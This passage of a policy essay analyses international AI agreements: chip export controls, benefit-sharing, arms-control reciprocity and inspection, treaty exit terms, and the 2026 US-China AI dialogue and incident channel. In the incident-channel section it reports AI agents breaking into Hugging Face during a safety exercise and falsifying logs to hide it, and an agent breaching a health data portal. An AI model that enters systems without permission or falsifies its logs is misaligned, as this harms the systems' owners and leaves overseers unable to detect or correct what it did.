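O'Keefe worries that recipients could leave an agreement with shared chips or models and then build the systems it was meant to prevent. He wants sharing arrangements that still work if a recipient defects. Cloud computing and supervised access to models do well by that standard, but they are also the benefits that leave a country most dependent on its supplier.

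### Who trusts whom to keep sharing?

The supplier might break the agreement instead. Suppose a country closes an AI programme worth 10 to it in return for benefits worth 2 a year for ten years. The promised benefits total 20, but once the programme is gone, the supplier can save money by withholding them. If they stop after three years, the country has given up 10 for 6. It should refuse the deal unless it expects the benefits to last more than five years. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country that had planned around such benefits could end up more vulnerable than before if the supplier withdrew them.

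The record of foreign aid gives such a country reason to be sceptical. Rich countries have long had a UN target of spending 0.7 percent of national income on aid, but only five of 31 exceeded it in 2023. Companies, too, can be tempted to abandon a promise to share wealth once there is more of it to share. OpenAI initially capped investors' returns and promised anything above the cap to a non-profit. Dennis and colleagues cite press reports that the company was planning to drop this arrangement to attract investors.

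An exchange in small steps would reduce the risk. If the country closed a tenth of its programme each year, it would give up 1 and receive 2 each year, and could stop as soon as the supplier did. An AI programme may be hard to divide this way, because half a research team may not produce half the results. The supplier could also pay in advance, or put shares in its AI companies into an independent fund. The fund would be harder to cancel than an annual aid budget, although the companies' home government could still tax or freeze it.

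Recipients also have some leverage. They could restart their programmes, which would worry a supplier only if the programmes had been promising. They could also close their markets to the supplier's AI companies. One poor country doing this would have little effect, but a large group of middle powers might have more, so the LaForge and Orr proposal could help hold the leading countries to a benefit-sharing deal as well as to safety tests.

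### An offer to one country, a threat to another

Chips in return for safety rules can sound generous or menacing, depending on what a country could buy before.

| Before the agreement | If the country accepts the rules | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| It could buy as many chips as it liked | It keeps its access | It loses its access |
| It could buy a limited number | It can buy more | It loses its allowance |
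| It could buy none | It can start buying | Nothing changes |

For the country in the first row, the agreement is a threat, because the country must accept new rules just to keep what it had. Refusing leaves it worse off than before, which is how Hurd describes coercion. The country in the last row receives the same agreement as an offer. All three cases count as mutual benefit by the test applied to the Montreal trade ban, because members withhold only the goods the agreement covers. The country in the first row is still likely to resent the agreement and look for other suppliers.

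American export controls already treat countries differently. Washington restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a broader rule that also covered the parameters of the most advanced models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes three groups: close allies with almost no restrictions, countries under arms embargoes (including China and Russia) that already could not buy the chips, and a large group in between, some of which would have had a cap on their purchases. In *US AI Leadership Needs Smarter Controls*, Turkel quotes critics, including the American semiconductor industry's trade association, who called the system unenforceable and complained that it kept American companies out of important markets. The Trump administration planned to repeal the rule before it was due to take effect that May.

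Belfield uses this baseline to defend the Secure Chips Agreement against the charge that it would antagonize China. When he wrote in 2024, the controls already denied China advanced chips, so the agreement would have given it a way to regain access. Chinese officials might instead compare the offer with the period before October 2022, when China could buy the chips freely, and may see little generosity in restoring access with conditions. Belfield accepts that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both large importers without strong regulation of frontier AI, could object to new limits.

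The export controls encourage a country to adopt safety rules only if doing so would get the controls relaxed. If Washington wants to keep its lead, it will not lift a ban because another country has good safety rules, so the ban gives that country no reason to adopt them. If Washington sells chips for money or diplomatic support, a country can get them without adopting the rules. The think tank CNAS (2025) advised the US government to build data centres with the Gulf states, under safeguards that would stop those states from overtaking the US in computing. It also recommended offering useful AI applications abroad to reduce other countries' demand for advanced computing of their own. Both recommendations use access to AI to protect an American advantage, and chips promised for that purpose are hard to also offer as a reward for adopting safety rules.

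Frequent policy changes weaken the incentive further. A government deciding whether to regulate its AI companies for the next ten years needs to know that its chips will keep arriving under the next American president. Other governments have reason to doubt this because the United States withdrew from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran.

### Keeping the benefit from outsiders

All these agreements depend on members being able to withhold something valuable, and it is doubtful that AI models qualify. In early 2025 Dennis and colleagues judged that the best downloadable models were fairly close to the best closed ones. People in more than 150 countries had downloaded such models hundreds of millions of times. If free models trail closed ones by six months, for example, expulsion delays a country's access to a given level of capability by six months. A school or tax office would hardly notice the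 delay, but it could matter a great deal to a cyber defence agency if attackers already had the newer model.

The size of this lag depends partly on non-members. Members could agree to stop releasing the parameters of their best models, but a company in a non-member country could go on releasing its own. Chinese companies are an example, which is a strong reason to bring China into any agreement that uses access to models as a reward.

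Belfield's plan has a good answer to this, because even a free model needs chips to run on. If one chip can serve 100 people at once, serving a million at once would take 10,000 chips. Training at the frontier takes far more. Belfield expects that by 2030 the largest training run could use 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023. This would require tens of millions of H100-equivalents and about 5 gigawatts of electricity. Hardware on that scale can't be downloaded like a model, and it would be hard to hide. Many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each of the nuclear industry's dual-use goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Large-scale computing therefore remains *excludable*, meaning suppliers can deny it to those who break the rules, even when models spread freely.

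Belfield acknowledges that exclusion also gives countries a reason to smuggle chips, make their own or find training methods that need fewer of them. In 2024 he thought that smuggling was small in scale and that China was years, if not decades, from an independent supply of advanced chips. Scher and colleagues' estimate of 100,000 to a million smuggled H100s is less reassuring, though even a million is far fewer than the tens of millions in Belfield's projection.

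Chinese production is the greater threat to these plans, even if China's chips don't match Nvidia's best. A country with plenty of electricity could replace one Nvidia chip with four that are each a quarter as fast, at least for serving a model to many users. If China sold such chips without conditions, other countries could refuse the safety rules and still have a supplier. O'Keefe concludes that a successful Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken Chips for Peace unless China was a member.

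Even a complete chip ban would be more effective at slowing AI development in countries outside the agreement than at making their AI safe. If the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, a country with a fixed stock of chips could within two years train a model that would have taken nine times as much computation at the start. The country would probably still fall further behind members that kept buying chips, and that prospect might persuade a government interested in economic growth to comply. But its models would continue to improve, and they could become dangerous while remaining well behind the frontier.

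An agreement to halt frontier training would make access to models an even weaker reward. Once the members' closed models stopped improving, free models made elsewhere would catch up, and the members would have little left to withhold except chips.

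## Arms treaties between rivals and the logic of reciprocity

Even if neither chip controls nor market pressure could stop the United States or China from training a forbidden model, each could still try to deter the other by threatening to resume its own training. Washington and Moscow limited their nuclear forces in much the same way for half a century. No outside authority could make either comply, and a severe penalty might have started the war they were trying to avoid.

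### How long can cheating stay hidden?

Suppose two governments each choose in every period whether to race or hold back. Each gets *R* if both hold back and *P* if both race (*P* no longer stands for a penalty). A government that races while the other holds back gets *T*. The *discount factor*, *d*, measures how much a government cares about the future. If *d* is 0.9, a gain in the next period is worth 90 percent of the same gain now.

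A government that always keeps the agreement gets *R* in every period, which is worth *R* / (1 − *d*) in total. Suppose instead that it cheats, and that after *k* periods its rival finds out and races for good. The cheater gets *T* for *k* periods and *P* from then on. Multiplying both totals by 1 − *d*, keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating if

*R* ≥ (1 − *d*<sup>*k*</sup>) × *T* + *d*<sup>*k*</sup> × *P*

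which rearranges to

*d*<sup>*k*</sup> ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*)

The table applies this with *d* = 0.9.

| *T* (racing alone) | *R* (joint restraint) | *P* (joint racing) | *d*<sup>*k*</sup> must be at least | Longest delay at which restraint holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 6 periods |
| 50 | 3 | 1 | 0.96 | Fails even at 1 period |
| 5 | 3 | −100 | 0.02 | 37 periods |

With *T* at 5 and *P* at 1, keeping the agreement is worth 30. Cheating brings 28.7 if it stays hidden for six periods and 30.9 if it stays hidden for seven.

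Officials who expect a short lead in AI to be decisive think *T* is closer to 50. The formula may even understate their temptation, because it assumes that the cheater drops back to *P* once its rival responds, which wouldn't happen if the cheater's lead had become permanent.

If joint racing is a disaster (−100 for each side), restraint can survive a very long delay if the threat to race is believable. A government that discovers cheating may prefer to stay behind rather than join such a race. It will carry out the threat only if being left behind is even worse.

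In all these cases, a country gains by racing alone. But if a country racing alone would also lose control of its AI, *T* falls below *R*, and cheating is unattractive no matter how long it stays hidden. The two governments are then playing the assurance game.

### Four treaties without an enforcer

| Treaty | Main limits | How the parties checked | Notice needed to leave | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
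| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Size, guns and total tonnage of the largest warships | Spies and news reports | Two years, with no exit before the end of 1936 | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty (1972) | Defences against long-range missiles | Satellites and other national intelligence | Six months | The United States left in 2002 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty (1987) | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Satellites, and inspections until 2001 | Six months | The United States left in 2019 |
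| New START (2010) | 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers | Satellites, data exchanges and 18 inspections a year | Three months | It expired in February 2026 |

The Washington treaty limited the capital ships, the largest warships, of the United States, Britain and Japan to a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3, with smaller shares for France and Italy. It gave no party the right to inspect the others. A battleship took years to build in a dockyard that spies could watch, so other navies would learn of a large violation long before the ship could fight. Each party gained from the others' restraint. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* recounts that Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted limits on his own fleet because the Americans would have to shrink theirs.

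The treaty held back competition in large warships until the mid-1930s, while governments kept building other weapons. Companies under a limit on AI training could similarly put their money into better algorithms.

Japan ended the treaty legally, by giving notice on 29 December 1934. Its government complained that the lower ratio harmed "our national prestige", according to *Full Security*, a newspaper report from the time. Japan's statement in the State Department's records shows that it had wanted all the powers to give notice together, but none of the others agreed. Hull (1934), in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State*, expressed the American government's regret but accepted that any nation may decline to renew a treaty. The U.S. Naval Institute recounts that American and British leaders expected to win a naval race, and the Los Angeles Times announced, "So now for a naval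 race!" Reciprocity only works on a government that prefers joint restraint to a race. Japan's leaders no longer did, so the prospect of a race could not keep them in the treaty.

The ABM Treaty eventually limited each side to one missile defence site with 100 interceptors. Strong defences in one country would give its rival a reason to build more offensive missiles, so limiting defences could also slow the offensive race. The two sides did not need identical aims. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) argues that the Nixon administration pursued disarmament, stability and American advantage in the same negotiation.

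President George W. Bush announced the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in December 2001, saying the treaty hindered defences against terrorists and rogue states. The Soviet Union had warned in 1991 that such a withdrawal would be a reason to leave START, the treaty that cut long-range nuclear forces. Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* notes that Russia nevertheless stayed in START and negotiated another treaty on warheads. The two presidents signed it in May 2002, before the withdrawal took effect. Russia did abandon START II, but that treaty had never come into force. The United States faced few consequences at the time for leaving, probably because Russia could not afford an arms race.

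The INF Treaty shows how long a response can take. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned missile. Russia denied it, and the United States did not leave the treaty until 2019. By then it also wanted to match the missiles of China, which the treaty did not bind. The delay *k* therefore has to include the years a government spends arguing and hesitating after it detects a breach. An occasional paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) contends that Washington typically avoids serious action over violations to protect the negotiating process, and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. Wolfsthal's *Why Arms Control?* (2020) counters that verified treaties arguably kept the nuclear arms race from getting worse. Both could be right, because a treaty can restrain most weapons while one violation goes unanswered.

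### New START and its expiry

New START gave the United States and Russia a detailed view of each other's long-range nuclear forces. At ten of the 18 yearly inspections, inspectors could choose a missile at short notice and count its warheads. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as inspectors could still count them. Russia also gave 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left its Votkinsk factory, so the United States could watch for it by satellite.

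Hiding fifty warheads would have added about 3 percent to a force of 1,550, so the payoff from cheating (*T*) was only slightly above the payoff from mutual cooperation (*R*).

Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 and stopped sending data. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that both governments still said they were keeping to the numerical limits. This is some evidence that reciprocity can outlast inspections when cheating gains little. But the evidence relies heavily on the governments' own word, and perhaps neither wanted more warheads at the time.

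Article XIV of New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed a term of ten years and one extension of up to five, which the parties used in 2021. In September 2025 Russia offered to observe the limits for one more year, but the United States did not respond, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary for arms control, argued that a treaty with only one other nuclear power no longer made sense. China's arsenal had grown from 200 warheads to more than 600 since 2020. China refuses to join a wider treaty, arguing that its arsenal is far smaller than those of the United States and Russia, and Russia wants any such treaty to count British and French weapons.

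The day after the expiry, the Kremlin said both sides wanted talks as soon as possible. The two countries had also agreed to restore high-level contact between their militaries. Six months later, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In late September, the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

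On 19 November Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* points out that they set no timetable and did not mention a three-way agreement to cut arsenals. In *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin's Summit*, Cole (2026) interviewed an analyst who thought China had avoided committing to nuclear negotiations it considers unfair.

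China's growth weakened a bargain that bound only two other countries. An AI agreement between the United States and China would have the same problem if a third country approached the frontier, because each side would be limiting itself in return for restraint from only one of its serious competitors.

### Why inspection can reveal too much

Rivals seldom agree to limit weapons, even though doing so could save money and reduce danger. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) finds the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, incomplete, because a government could remove that fear by letting inspectors look wherever they liked. In the formula above, instant detection and response would make *k* zero and *d*<sup>*k*</sup> equal to 1. Restraint would then hold however large *T* was, even in the case that failed with *T* at 50, as long as both sides preferred joint restraint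 to joint racing.

They argue that the obstacle is everything else inspectors would see. In their model, one state may arm while another monitors it. For an agreement to work, monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating, but it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it learns, by attacking or by building up its own forces. If, on a scale of openness from 0 to 100, inspectors need 60 to be confident and the host is safe only up to 40, no agreement is possible, although both sides would be better off with one. A new sensor that lowered the inspectors' need to 35 would make an agreement possible at any level between 35 and 40.

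Iraq had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. They wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes and also guarded Saddam. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials mostly took his obstruction as a sign of guilt, which contributed to the invasion of 2003.

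Between the world wars, the great powers could limit battleships without inspectors but could not agree on aircraft. Factories that made civilian planes could soon make bombers, so only inspectors could tell what a country was preparing. Britain opposed inspection partly because it would reveal how few supplies its forces had. One minister worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard". Evidence of the shortage would have given France reason to doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

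In the INF talks, American and Soviet negotiators found a way to verify compliance without exposing too many military secrets. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realized it could not accept them at its own sites. It later proposed intrusive inspections at a single production facility. A sensor at the exit would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. Some cheating would remain possible, but both governments judged the inspections good enough and the risk to their secrets small.

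Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three cases account for almost 40 percent of all arming in the past two centuries. That figure measures how important the cases are, not how much of the arming the trade-off caused. In the INF case, Soviet leaders became willing to accept inspections largely because they decided their generals had been hiding waste and incompetence rather than vital secrets. A new leadership with different priorities might have reached that view more easily than its predecessors, so politics may explain part of what Coe and Vaynman attribute to the trade-off. Still, the documents they quote from several countries express the same fear, which makes it hard to dismiss as an excuse.

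### What inspectors would see in a data centre

A limit on the construction of very large data centres would be the AI equivalent of the battleship treaty. These sites take months to build, and satellites and spies could find most of them without the owner's help. A limit on how operators use the chips inside is closer to the failed attempts to limit aircraft, because a forbidden training run looks much like permitted work from outside.

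Coe and Vaynman mention that the interwar powers could have tried banning all motor vehicles, civilian and military, so that nobody had to tell them apart. That would have been far too costly. A compute threshold is a milder version of the same idea. It covers every training run above a certain size, whatever the purpose, so it also prevents useful models from being trained.

Secrets in a data centre are unusually easy to steal. A spy who copies a model's parameters has the finished model, whereas one who sees a missile factory must still build the missiles. Knowledge of training methods would also help the inspecting country's own developers, so careless inspection could spread the capability the agreement was meant to limit.

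Inspection is also safer for the host when the facilities belong to civilian firms that play no part in its security. This favours inspecting commercial data centres before armed forces and intelligence agencies come to rely on them, because the buildings are likely to hold more secrets the longer governments wait.

AI inspections could follow the example of the INF sensor and answer only one narrow question. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors check that groups of chips have only slow links to one another. This can limit training without inspectors reading the models. A neutral agency could also carry out the inspections and report only whether the host was complying, if both sides trusted it to keep everything else secret.

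The strictness of an agreement affects how closely inspectors must look. Coe and Vaynman observe that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because the first hidden weapon changes the balance far more when the other side has none. A ban on superintelligence resembles the limit of zero, so it would require the most intrusive inspection in the places where governments have most to hide.

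### How should an AI agreement end?

All four treaties ended by expiry or lawful departure, so the rules for ending an AI agreement could matter as much as its inspections. Finke reviewed the exit terms of eight international agreements, including START, the Washington treaty and the ABM Treaty. None included a test for whether its purpose had been achieved and the restrictions could end. Most had terms for members that wanted to leave early.

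He proposes a five-year limit on the computation used for AI training. During that time, a new organization would work out the conditions for safely raising the limit, covering AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on these conditions after five years, they could extend the limit for two more years or let it end. A member could withdraw on four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

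Finke postpones the conditions because nobody can yet specify them well. The Vienna Convention on ozone also began with research, but his limit would apply from the start. He finds problems with each of the other tests he considers. For example, a council of experts might weigh unemployment against extinction differently from the governments it advised. If the limit could rise only after a period without AI accidents, someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an accident. Requiring the members to agree on the final conditions protects governments from rules they consider too strict or too lax.

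But that protection would also let a government that wants to resume racing end the limit without breaking it, by rejecting every set of conditions and refusing the extension. New START's limits lapsed in much the same way when Washington left Russia's last offer unanswered. Finke suggests that a chosen group of members might decide instead, but a great power outside that group would probably be reluctant to sign.

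A known end date also weakens reciprocity before it arrives. If cheating takes a year to detect and both sides expect to race after the fifth year, a government loses nothing by cheating in the final year. Its rival can foresee this and may cheat earlier. Finke recognizes the related danger that developers who expect the limit to lapse will spend the last months preparing for a burst of training. A good chance of renewal would help, because a government caught cheating could then lose its rival's future restraint.

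The notice period is short because a country outside the agreement might acquire enough chips to match the members and start building a data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so members bound by a longer notice period might fall behind while waiting to leave. But a short period also gives members little warning about one another. A departing country that had kept its chips could begin a forbidden run on the day its notice expired. The MIRI draft's stricter exit terms protect the remaining members better but make leaving much harder for a country with a real emergency.

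If no outsider could catch up, Finke would omit the right to withdraw, partly because the Washington treaty was relatively successful. He says Japan gave notice of withdrawal at the end of a 24-year period, but it did so less than thirteen years after signing. The treaty also allowed members to withdraw, but only slowly, so its record supports delaying exit more than forbidding it.

Finke deliberately assumes that members cannot shut down one another's AI systems, and concludes that they would comply mainly to protect their reputations. A reputation for keeping agreements is valuable to a government that expects to need more of them. But the ABM case suggests that a powerful country may do little damage to its reputation by leaving a treaty lawfully, since Russia signed another treaty with the United States within months. And a government that expects AI to give it lasting superiority may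 think it will soon need fewer partners, so concern for its reputation would restrain it least when it was most tempted to cheat. Finke is unsure whether states with advanced AI would still gain much from trading with states without it.

But his assumption leaves out much of what reciprocity can do. He puts American models about seven months ahead of China's. With so small a lead, each government would have to expect that if it broke the agreement, the other would resume training too. That prospect could deter even a government that did not care about its reputation, but only if it did not expect to win the race before its rival could react.

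## What the United States and China agreed in 2026

So far, the United States and China have agreed to much less than proposed AI treaties would require. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI and to open a channel for warning each other about incidents. They did not agree to limit training, and neither gained the right to inspect or penalize the other.

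Each government published its own account of the result. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
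| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The American name for the talks is misleading, because "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The talks are not specifically about AI that is more capable than humans at everything, which is what the MIRI draft would prevent. The White House claimed that both leaders had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese text keeps the old one. This difference hardly matters in a conversation but would matter a great deal in a treaty, because a ban on "super intelligence" might cover every chatbot or no existing system, depending on whose definition applied.

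*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. A government that stopped answering the other's messages would therefore not violate any treaty.

### What happened in November

The two sides had already discussed AI once before the summit. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry had described a first dialogue during trade negotiations in the United States that month. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the dialogue. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the next round would take place on 27 November. It is unclear whether they met that day, and no result seems to be public.

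In a speech on 10 November, Bessent had said he expected the two countries to use the talks to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

One advantage of attaching the AI talks to trade negotiations is that the officials already meet regularly. But a quarrel about tariffs could interrupt the AI talks too. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

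Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision made with AI, and not to let AI act autonomously in "major military actions" (Reuters, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting includes this. The Chinese foreign ministry wrote only of keeping AI under human control and did not mention military limits, according to the Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* on volny.centrum.cz.

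The idea had a partial precedent in November 2024, when President Biden and Xi agreed that humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers far more, but he did not explain how much human involvement is enough. A commander might be allowed to approve a whole operation and leave the individual strikes to software, or might have to confirm each strike. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that in September the American defence secretary announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Whether that plan is compatible with the understanding depends largely on the meaning of "major". It is compatible if drones can choose targets in small actions and a person has to approve large ones.

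Udinmwen (2026) observes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be very hard, because satellites can be used to count missile silos but not to tell whether a person or a program ordered a launch.

### How a warning would reach the other side

The incident channel is the most concrete part of the September result, though it is still mostly a plan. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that, before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security.

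A government can only warn another about AI incidents it knows of, and companies run most of the models. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first have to require large AI companies to report serious incidents to their government. The two countries could then agree how serious an incident must be before one alerts the other, and assign technical staff to the work.

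Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) getting into computer systems without permission. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models have already done this, breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsifying logs to conceal it. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Falsified logs are a problem for any reporting rule because they may keep a company from discovering an incident until well after it has begun.

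Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's lower threshold would lead to earlier warnings. If an agent entered a hospital's network on Monday and the hospital stopped working on Thursday, a warning would be due on Monday under Triolo's threshold and on Thursday under Chan's. But Triolo's threshold would also produce many reports of break-ins that harmed nobody, and officials might stop reading them carefully.

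Chan's colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. If either affected nuclear command systems, she would want both leaders to be informed quickly.

The channel may be most valuable for telling accidents from attacks. Suppose Chinese officials find a foreign agent in a hospital network, and experience suggests that out of 100 such break-ins, 40 are accidents and 60 are attacks. They expect Washington to call after 90 percent of the accidents, and also after 30 percent of the attacks, pretending that those were accidents.

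| | Accidents | Attacks | Share that are accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington calls | 36 | 18 | 67 percent |
| Washington stays silent | 4 | 42 | 9 percent |

A call from Washington raises Chinese officials' estimate of the chance that the break-in was an accident from 40 to 67 percent, even though they assume that Washington sometimes lies. If Washington doesn't call, their estimate falls to 9 percent. So once a channel exists, a government that has caused an accident takes a risk by not using it. A call would provide no evidence only if attackers called as often as governments that had made a mistake.

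The warning also has to be useful without revealing too much. Triolo told VOA that the channel could help in periods of high tension but will last only if it protects sensitive information. The receiving country needs to know which systems are affected and how to recognize and stop the agent, but not the model's parameters or training methods. Disclosing the security flaw that the agent exploited is riskier, because the other country's spies could use the same flaw elsewhere. Coe and Vaynman found this kind of trade-off in arms inspections, but it is much milder here because the sender decides what to disclose.

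### Why the channel needs little trust

The channel rests on mutual benefit. A government that stopped sending warnings would probably stop receiving them, without anyone having to impose sanctions. The sender also benefits because a victim who knows that a break-in was accidental has less reason to retaliate. A government therefore has reason to report a serious accident that the other side is bound to notice, even if the other side has never reported anything.

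A government has less reason to report an accident that the victim hasn't noticed, because the report would be embarrassing and might lead to a demand for compensation. Reciprocity does little to solve this, because neither government can tell how many warnings the other has withheld. We should therefore expect the governments to use the channel much more reliably for visible emergencies than for near misses, although both sides would probably learn more from near misses.

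This is a very shallow agreement in the sense used by Downs and colleagues. Both governments would probably want to prevent such a misunderstanding even without an agreement, so if they reliably sent warnings, that would be poor evidence that they would also honour a limit on training. The Cold War hotline, to which some have compared the channel, also only gave two rivals a way to talk.

### What the two governments want

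Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence (SI) "exactly where it is" and claimed China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). In Shenzhen, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, supports dialogue but insists it must not "drift toward global governance".

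After Shenzhen, Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they destroyed trillions of dollars of value. According to Frudd, he also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". A leader who believes this has the preferences of a player in a prisoner's dilemma, who would rather defect whatever the other side does.

Bessent defends the race on safety grounds, arguing that attackers are using Chinese models and that the best protection for the United States is to have its own companies at the frontier. If he is right about the attacks, slowing down would weaken American defenses. His argument does much less to address accidents at American companies. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were built with an American company's models, and a larger lead over China would not have stopped them.

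Xi prefers to talk about human control and international rules. At the White House he said that AI should always remain under human control. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, when asked whether talks with the United States were enough to govern AI, said the UN should be the main channel. In July Xi told a conference in Shanghai that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country". He later proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies, which The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) describes as an alternative to costly Western systems.

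These proposals suit China's interests as well as its stated principles. Many developing countries have a vote at the UN, and Chinese companies would gain users if those countries adopted open models. Human control does not require a slower pace either, since a government can endorse it while its companies train larger models every year. In public, neither government is offering to stop AI development, and they disagree mainly about who should write the rules.

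Being behind gives China another reason to distrust a limit. A freeze on frontier training would preserve the American lead, much as the naval treaty of 1922 preserved a ratio that Japan came to resent. American policy strengthens this suspicion. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Chinese companies had been renting such chips in Southeast Asia to train models, according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*. Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'* reports that on 1 December China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of trying to suppress Chinese AI. Chinese officials could easily see a proposal for joint restraint as one more export control.

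Many Americans have the opposite fear, that China would sign a limit and then cheat. The National Institute for Public Policy shares this view and also thinks Washington tends to keep observing agreements after its opponents have stopped. If both are true, a treaty would restrain only the United States. Accusations of theft strengthen this fear in Washington. The Treasury has sanctioned Chinese AI start-ups for allegedly stealing trade secrets, and Beijing says the allegations have no factual basis.

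Neither suspicion is much of an obstacle to an incident channel, because the channel does not keep China behind the United States in AI and a government gains almost nothing by cheating on it.

### Could talks lead to limits?

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, advises the United States to talk to China about AI but sign nothing. This is sensible if you expect China to cheat, because talks alone create no promises to break. But it also rules out everything that requires a promise. A government that thinks it is in a race will not hold back a powerful model because of talks alone.

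The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues for talks on loss of control, meaning AI that escapes its developers' control. This is probably the best subject to start with, because neither country gains when its own system escapes. Talks might even change what the two governments want. If both came to believe that a more capable model could endanger its owner, they would be in the assurance game. But either side could exaggerate its fear to slow the other down. The channel could provide some evidence from real incidents, which would be more convincing than speeches.

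Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would begin more modestly, with how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. Gilad Abiri (2026), writing in the Chinese outlet Caixin, proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. His proposal overlaps with the comparison of testing methods that Bessent expects.

A shared standard for testing models before release would be easier to verify than a limit on training. If a Chinese company released an open-weight model, American officials could download it and run the tests themselves, without sending an inspector to China. They could not do this with a model that a company kept for its own use. The standard would also have to cover the safety of the tests themselves, since the Hugging Face break-in began with a safety exercise.

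The ozone agreements offer some hope for a gradual approach, since binding limits followed the Vienna Convention within two years. But the United States expected to gain from those limits even if it acted alone. The current US government regards staying ahead in AI as a national interest, so more meetings may only make the disagreement clearer.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September result may already be close to the most the two countries can agree on. He points out that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. He still sees value in talks that help both governments understand the risks. Sisson is a little more hopeful and thinks even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones.

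An incident channel could not verify a limit on training, because it is for reporting things that have gone wrong, and a forbidden training run that goes as planned produces no incident. To verify a limit, governments would still need the chip counts and inspections described earlier.

### Companies that want to slow down

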